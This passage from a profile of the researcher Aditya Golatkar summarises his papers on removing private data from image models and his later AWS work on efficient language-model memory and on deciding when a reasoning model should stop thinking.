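f(x) + ∇f(x) · (Δw₁ + … + Δw_N) / N

The output is linear in the weight changes, so this single model gives exactly the same answer as running all N models and averaging their outputs. To forget a shard, the owner subtracts that shard's weight change from the sum and divides by N − 1.

A transformer with only its last attention block linearised averaged 84.3% accuracy on seven image datasets, compared with 85.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same block. Merging 50 separately trained shards lowered this to 75.7%, and dropping 25 of the 50 lowered it by another 4.0%. As with LQF, the method performed poorly on tasks far from its pre-training. Splitting the data into 50 shards lowered accuracy on car models from 67.2% to 41.5%, while accuracy on pet breeds fell only from 94.5% to 91.3%.

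Linearising the whole network can double the computation needed to run it, but linearising only the last block adds little. Liu and colleagues also warn that splitting the data hurts accuracy on classes with few examples.

They also tested the linear models with differential privacy. On a dataset of bird species at ε = 1, training the whole last block gave 46.3% accuracy with the linear version and 11.0% with the ordinary one. When they trained only the block's few normalisation weights, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 46.7% and 45.9%. Linearity seems to help private training mainly when there are many weights to train.

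### Compositional diffusion models: combining image generators

Averaging models works for classifiers but not always for image generators. Averaging a model trained on birds with one trained on cars produced distorted pictures with pieces of both. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023), which Golatkar wrote as first author with Achille and two other colleagues, presents a better way to combine such models.

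A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, guided by the direction in which the current image becomes more probable. This direction is known as the score. If the training data is a mixture of n sources, the score of the whole is a weighted sum of the scores of the parts:

s(x, t) = w₁(x, t) s₁(x, t) + … + wₙ(x, t) sₙ(x, t)

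Here t is the point reached in the process, sᵢ is the score from the model trained on source i, and wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image x came from that source. A small classifier estimates these weights. At the start, the noise could turn into anything, so the weights are roughly equal. As a bird takes shape, the bird model's weight approaches one.

The first experiment split three datasets, of pets, birds and cars, into eight shards each. It measured results by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. One model trained on everything averaged an FID of 5.93, compared with 6.54 for the weighted combination and 19.20 for plain averaging. Combining models requires storing an extra model or adapter for every source and doing more computation at every step. Choosing one model at random for each step avoids most of that extra computation, but gave a worse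 FID of 8.36.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on parts of the photograph collection MSCOCO. On TIFA, which scores how well pictures match their prompts out of 100, the best combination of the resulting models got 83.81 and a model trained on the whole collection got 81.1. The abstract reports a 14.33% improvement, which matches the reduction in the gap between the score and 100, while the score itself rose by 3.3%. Splitting the data does not explain all of that rise, because the parts were sets of 1,000 photographs chosen by an aesthetic score, and each model trained on a single set already beat the one trained on the whole collection.

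### CPR: looking images up instead of learning them

Compartmentalisation can use smaller and smaller shards, until each holds a single image. A generator then does not need to train on the images, because it can look them up when it gets a prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) keeps private images in a store, finds those closest to the prompt, and feeds the average of their features to the generator. Deleting an image from the store removes it at once. The paper has six authors, with Golatkar again first.

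The danger is that the generator copies what it retrieves. CPR, short for Copy-Protected generation with Retrieval, limits this with a condition called near access-freeness, which Vyas and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It compares the generator p with a safe model that never had access to the private image. In its strict form, the condition for a prompt c is that every possible picture x satisfies

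log( p(x|c) / safe(x|c) ) ≤ k

When k is small, the generator is at most slightly more likely than the safe model to produce any given picture, including a copy of a private one.

One version of CPR averages the scores of the safe model and the retrieval model at every step. In theory, this samples from the geometric mean of their two distributions, which favours pictures that are likely under both models. If the retrieval model gives a near-copy a probability of 0.5 and the safe model gives it 0.0001, the geometric mean is about 0.007 before rescaling. This version meets a looser, averaged form of the condition and takes twice the computation. Another version needs less computation because it uses only one model at each step, for example by alternating between the two.

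With a store of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, the best version scored 83.17 on TIFA. The safe model alone scored 81.4, and generating from a single retrieved image with no safe model scored 66.45. An earlier method, which generates pictures and rejects those that break the limit, was five to ten times slower for the same protection.

The formal guarantee is weak in practice. Diffusion models do not give exact probabilities, so Golatkar and colleagues could only estimate k. They also ran the speed comparison at k = 1,500, which would allow a picture to be up to e^1500 times as probable as under the safe model. Better evidence comes from their similarity measurements, which showed that CPR's pictures were less like the retrieved images and closer to the prompts.

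### What each method guarantees

| Method | What the owner does on request | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Adjusts the weights and adds noise | Approximate removal |
| AdaMix | Nothing | Limited influence for every private example, with no removal |
| SAFE | Retrains or drops the affected adapters | Exact removal |
| Tangent Transformers | Subtracts a shard's weight change | Exact removal |
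| Compositional diffusion | Drops or retrains a source's model | Exact removal, if the classifier that sets the weights is retrained too |
| CPR | Deletes the image from the store | Exact removal, and limited copying until then |

Exact removal leaves the model just as it would have been without the data, but it covers only data in the shards or the store. All four later systems build on a network pre-trained on other images, and none can remove an image from that network. If another shard holds a duplicate of a withdrawn photograph, the duplicate stays. Dukler and colleagues cite a finding that the guarantee can fail when people decide what to withdraw after seeing how the model behaves, and Golatkar points out that the choice of shards may itself carry information about the removed examples.

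SAFE has an approximate version for owners who want to retrain less often. It uses differential privacy to limit what an adapter learns from neighbouring shards, and can handle eight requests before retraining. On car models, this version lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 51.0%.

Compartmentalisation also requires planning. Unlike scrubbing, it cannot help the owner of an existing network who never split the data, except by training again.

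## Language models, reasoning costs and the present role, 2024 to 2026

From mid-2024, a few months after CPR, Golatkar's papers at AWS turned to language models and shifted from protecting data to reducing computation. The csauthors publication index lists at least 22 papers between 2018 and 2025 on its page *Aditya Golatkar*. The 2024 entries still include Tangent Transformers and CPR, but all three from 2025 are about running or adapting language models with less computation.

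Golatkar is fourth author on the first three language-model papers, B'MOJO, PICASO and Expansion Span, and second and corresponding author on the fourth, Re-FORC.

### Memory that fades

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its context window, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length, and the model loses any token that drops out of the window. A state space model instead keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, the state x, and updates it with each token u:

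x_t = A(u_t) x_{t−1} + B(u_t) u_t

Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but A shrinks what is already in the state. If A were 0.9 at every step, a token's contribution would fall to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 more tokens.

This is a different kind of forgetting from the one in Golatkar's doctoral work. The model gradually forgets the text it is reading, but its weights do not change, so it keeps what it learned from its training data.

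Hybrid models add some attention, the transformer's token-by-token comparison, to a state space model. Earlier hybrids could recall only the most recent tokens word for word. *B'MOJO*, a NeurIPS paper by Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), proposed a model that also stores a new token verbatim if the state predicted it poorly. In a long contract, for example, the state might predict the standard wording but not an account number, so the model would store the number.

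B'MOJO beat existing state space and hybrid models on synthetic recall tasks. It predicted ordinary text about as well as transformers of similar size, up to 1.4 billion weights. It still worked on texts of 32,000 tokens after training on texts of at most 8,000.

The drawback of B'MOJO is that it chooses what to keep before the question arrives. *Expansion Span* (Nunez, Zancato and colleagues, 2025) delays that choice. The method divides the earlier text into blocks and computes a short summary of each. When new tokens arrive, it compares them with the summaries and retrieves the best-matching blocks in full.

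Models trained on 2,048-token sequences could adapt in this way to sequences up to eight times longer. However, Nunez and colleagues used retrieval only during fine-tuning and evaluated the models with full attention. Their main results therefore support retrieval as an efficient way to train on long texts, but are weaker evidence that it would work as a memory when the model is in use.

Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025), in *PICASO*, presented at the ICLR conference, dealt with the cost of reading several documents before answering a question. A state space model can read each document in advance and store the resulting state. The difficulty is in combining the states. For a model with one layer, the state after reading document 1 and then document 2 is exactly

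x(1, 2) = A(2) x(1) + x(2)

This is an approximation for real models, which have many layers. The result also depends on the order of the documents, because the last one's contribution is reduced least. Suppose the two states are the numbers 4 and 6, and each document halves what came before it. One order gives ½ × 4 + 6 = 8 and the other gives ½ × 6 + 4 = 7. PICASO uses the average, 7.5.

Ten documents have about 3.6 million possible orders, but the average over them can be calculated without computing each one. A faster version averages only over rotations of the list and does almost as well. Liu and colleagues report that PICASO kept 91% of the benefit of reading the documents in full and was 5.4 times faster. After less than a day of fine-tuning on one GPU, a model with 2.7 billion weights matched full reading on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

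PICASO is the closest of the three to Golatkar's earlier research. Like Tangent Transformers, which has the same first author, it prepares parts separately and combines them by averaging. Deleting a document's state from PICASO's store would remove that document, much as deleting an image does in CPR, although the store is meant to improve speed.

### Re-FORC: deciding when to stop thinking

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. More working often helps, but it is unnecessary on an easy question and may not help on a very hard one. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that predicts how much a model would benefit from more working. Renos Zabounidis, of Carnegie Mellon University, did the work as an intern at AWS. The preprint came out in November 2025, and the paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference,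 in 2026.

The quantity to maximise is

J = E[R] − λT

R is the reward for the best answer found, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. T is the amount of computation, and λ is the weight the user gives to each unit of it. There is no correct value of λ. An early version of the paper gives the example of an agent deciding whether a fruit is edible. The right answer is useless if the fruit spoils while the agent is thinking, but a botanist classifying the same fruit for an encyclopedia can wait.

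To train the forecaster, Zabounidis and colleagues had a model work through mathematics problems using up to 8,192 tokens. They cut each chain of reasoning at regular intervals and made the model answer from each cut. A chain cut at 1,024 tokens, paired with the model's answers at 2,048, is a training example of the effect of another 1,024 tokens. The forecaster uses the model's internal activations to predict the reward at steps of 512 tokens. The reasoning model does not change.

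The decision rule comes from a puzzle in economics known as Pandora's box. A player faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, must pay to open each one, and may keep only the best prize. The solution gives every box a number, the Gittins index, which is the size of prize in hand at which opening that box would just pay for itself. For a reasoning model, opening a box means thinking for t more tokens. Let p be the predicted chance that this leads to a right answer. If the best answer so far has expected reward g, a right answer adds 1 − g, so the break-even point is where p(1 − g) = λt, or

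g = 1 − λt/p

With p = 0.6 and λt = 0.15, this gives g = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The system compares 0.75 with the estimated reward of its best answer so far. If that estimate is 0.5, more thinking has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for a cost of 0.15, so the model continues. If the estimate is 0.8, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is less than the cost, so the model stops and gives that answer.

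The system can also use this index to choose between models. Suppose a larger model has a 0.8 chance of success at a cost of 0.4, which gives it an index of 0.5. The system tries the smaller model first, even though the larger one is more likely to be right. It switches to the larger model only if the smaller one's answer has an estimated reward below 0.5 and more work by the smaller model looks less promising than trying the larger one.

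In the puzzle, opening a box reveals the prize, but further thinking doesn't reveal whether a model's answer is right, so Re-FORC has to use another forecast in place of the prize. If the forecast is 0.6 now and would still be 0.6 after more thinking, the formula gives the extra thinking a gain of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, though the real gain may be zero. A higher λ can partly compensate for this.

### How much it saved

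The tests used the versions of Qwen3, an openly available model family from Alibaba, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MATH500 and three American school competitions, AMC 2024, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, stopping early used 26% less computation than fixed cut-offs at the same accuracy, and 21% less than DeepConf, a method that relies on the model's confidence in its own reasoning. Part of the reduction came from giving up on the hardest problems, on which the models spent a smaller share of their tokens when λ was high. This follows from the formula, but someone with a hard problem may not want it.

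Switching between the three models gave a peak accuracy 1.7 percentage points above that of the largest model alone. This is a narrow lead on such small benchmarks, since each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

The largest gains came from letting a model attempt a problem many times and deciding during or after each attempt where to direct more effort. On the three competition benchmarks, Re-FORC beat the best DeepConf variant by 13.9 points with the smallest model, 8.4 with the middle one and 7.5 with the largest, an average of 9.9. Some of that lead probably comes from training the forecaster on mathematics problems with known answers. The tests don't show how well it would forecast on legal or medical questions, which often have no answer key to train on.

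These are the figures in the current preprint. The *Re-FORC* abstract for a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and the *Re-FORC* abstract on the ICML site give others:

| Result | Workshop, 2025 | ICML abstract | Current preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation saved by stopping early | 26% | up to 24% | 26% (4-billion model) |
| Computation saved in matching the largest model | 55% | up to 12% | 10% or 12% |
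| Accuracy gained over the largest model | 4% at equal computation | 1.7 points at peak | 1.7 points at peak |
| Accuracy gained with repeated attempts | 7% to 11% | 8.8 points | 9.9 points |

The columns do not all use the same benchmarks or baselines, but the drop from 55% to about 12% is still large. It makes the case for switching between models much weaker than it looked in 2025, while early stopping has held up better.

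Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster takes a lot of computation to train, and that its occasional overconfidence leads the system to keep working on problems the model cannot solve. Its forecasts improve as the model's reasoning gets longer, so they are least reliable at the start, when the system has to choose a model.

### Position at Amazon

Re-FORC is also the best evidence of where Golatkar works now. The 2026 version lists Golatkar under AWS Agentic AI ("agentic" systems carry out tasks with some independence) and gives an Amazon address for correspondence. PICASO, from February 2025, gave Golatkar's affiliation as AWS AI Labs. Achille and Soatto changed affiliation in the same way between the two papers, so the change was more likely a reorganisation or a move by the whole group than a new job for Golatkar alone.

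The dissertation and the Amazon papers show that Golatkar's home page is out of date. A copy stored in December 2025 still describes Golatkar as a PhD student at UCLA, with a university email address and no publication after 2022. Amazon does not appear to have a public staff page for Golatkar that would give the missing job title.

Re-FORC is the latest paper in the csauthors list, which runs to December 2025. A July 2026 copy of ML Anthology ends earlier, with PICASO. These indexes can lag by months, so they may be missing newer work or a recent change of employer.

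Golatkar has made few public comments outside the papers. The home page lists one talk, at the Amazon Machine Learning Conference in 2020, and no interviews or statements on AI policy, but it is far out of date and could easily be missing some. An Amazon Science profile of Achille described his work with Golatkar on unlearning and mentioned Golatkar as a fellow doctoral student, but quoted only Achille and Soatto.

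The closest Golatkar has come to a statement on AI risk is a passage on wider impact in the 2026 version of Re-FORC, which he wrote with five co-authors. They write that cheaper reasoning could speed up the automation of knowledge work, with possible effects on the labour market. They also warn that a badly calibrated forecaster could cut reasoning short on important questions, and that their method does not improve the underlying model's correctness or safety. ICML requires authors to include a statement of this kind, so the passage is weak evidence of Golatkar's views on AI risk.
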